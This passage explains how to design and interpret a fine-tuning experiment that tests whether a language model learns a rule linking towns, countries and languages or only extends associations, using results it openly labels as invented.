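The experiment uses five copies trained on the original text and five trained on the shuffled text, with new random assignments each time. The repetition matters because each copy provides only ten independent tests, one for each held-out town. A model that connects a town with the right language will probably get all 20 residents right, so the 200 people in these towns can't be counted as separate tests.

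Here are two invented sets of results, averaged over the copies:

| Test | Guessing | Invented set A | Invented set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right language in familiar towns | 20% | 96% | 97% |
| The same, after shuffling | 20% | 21% | 44% |
| Right language in held-out towns | 20% | 24% | 88% |
| Newcomers: language of the old country | 20% | 5% | 83% |
| Neighbours: the coincidental season | 25% | 81% | 28% |
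| Reversed: right resident of a town | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Verbal: town doesn't predict season | 50% | 92% | 94% |

Set A favours association. The model predicts that people speak the same language as neighbours whose language it has seen, but it can only guess in towns where it has seen none. It rarely predicts that newcomers speak the language of their old country, and it extends coincidental patterns in season of birth to neighbours almost as readily as it extends languages. It also answers that a person's town doesn't predict their season of birth, but then predicts the season from the town.

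Interpolation would produce much the same results, because people from the same town resemble each other. To distinguish it from a rule, the team could add jobs, hobbies and ages, and make some people resemble the residents of another town in everything except their address. These details shouldn't matter if the model relies on the link between town and language, but if it compares whole descriptions, they should shift some of its answers to the other town's language.

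The results from Set B favour a rule. The model answers correctly for towns where it has never seen anyone's language, allows for newcomers and mostly ignores the coincidental seasons. The 44% after shuffling suggests that it sometimes relies on the facts about countries even when the recorded residents contradict them. Two chained associations, town to country and country to language, could explain the result for held-out towns, but not why the model treats newcomers differently.

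But set B doesn't show that the model learned the rule from the fine-tuning text. It had surely learned from pre-training that people tend to speak the language of their country and don't change it within a week of moving. To test whether the model can learn a new rule, the team could arrange the countries in a ring and give everyone the language of the next country clockwise. General knowledge would then lead to the wrong answer, and a correct statement of the rule would be stronger evidence of learning, because the model couldn't have taken it from what people usually write about languages.

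Some results would remain ambiguous:

- **About half right in held-out towns.** The model may apply a rule unreliably, or it may lack some of the links it needs. Asking each question in ten wordings would help, since random slips should vary between wordings while a missing link should cause the same failure every time.
- **Wrong without written steps, right with them.** The model has the facts, but its written steps may follow a general rule or a chain of associations.
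- **Right in held-out towns, wrong about newcomers.** As with Ana, the model may be relying on associations or on a rule without exceptions.
- **Wrong on the reversed question.** Because of the reversal curse, the near-guessing in both invented sets is weak evidence against a rule about languages.
- **Right in some copies, wrong in others.** The average may then describe none of them. If three copies get every held-out town right and two only guess, the average is 68%, but no single copy has a rule that works about two-thirds of the time.
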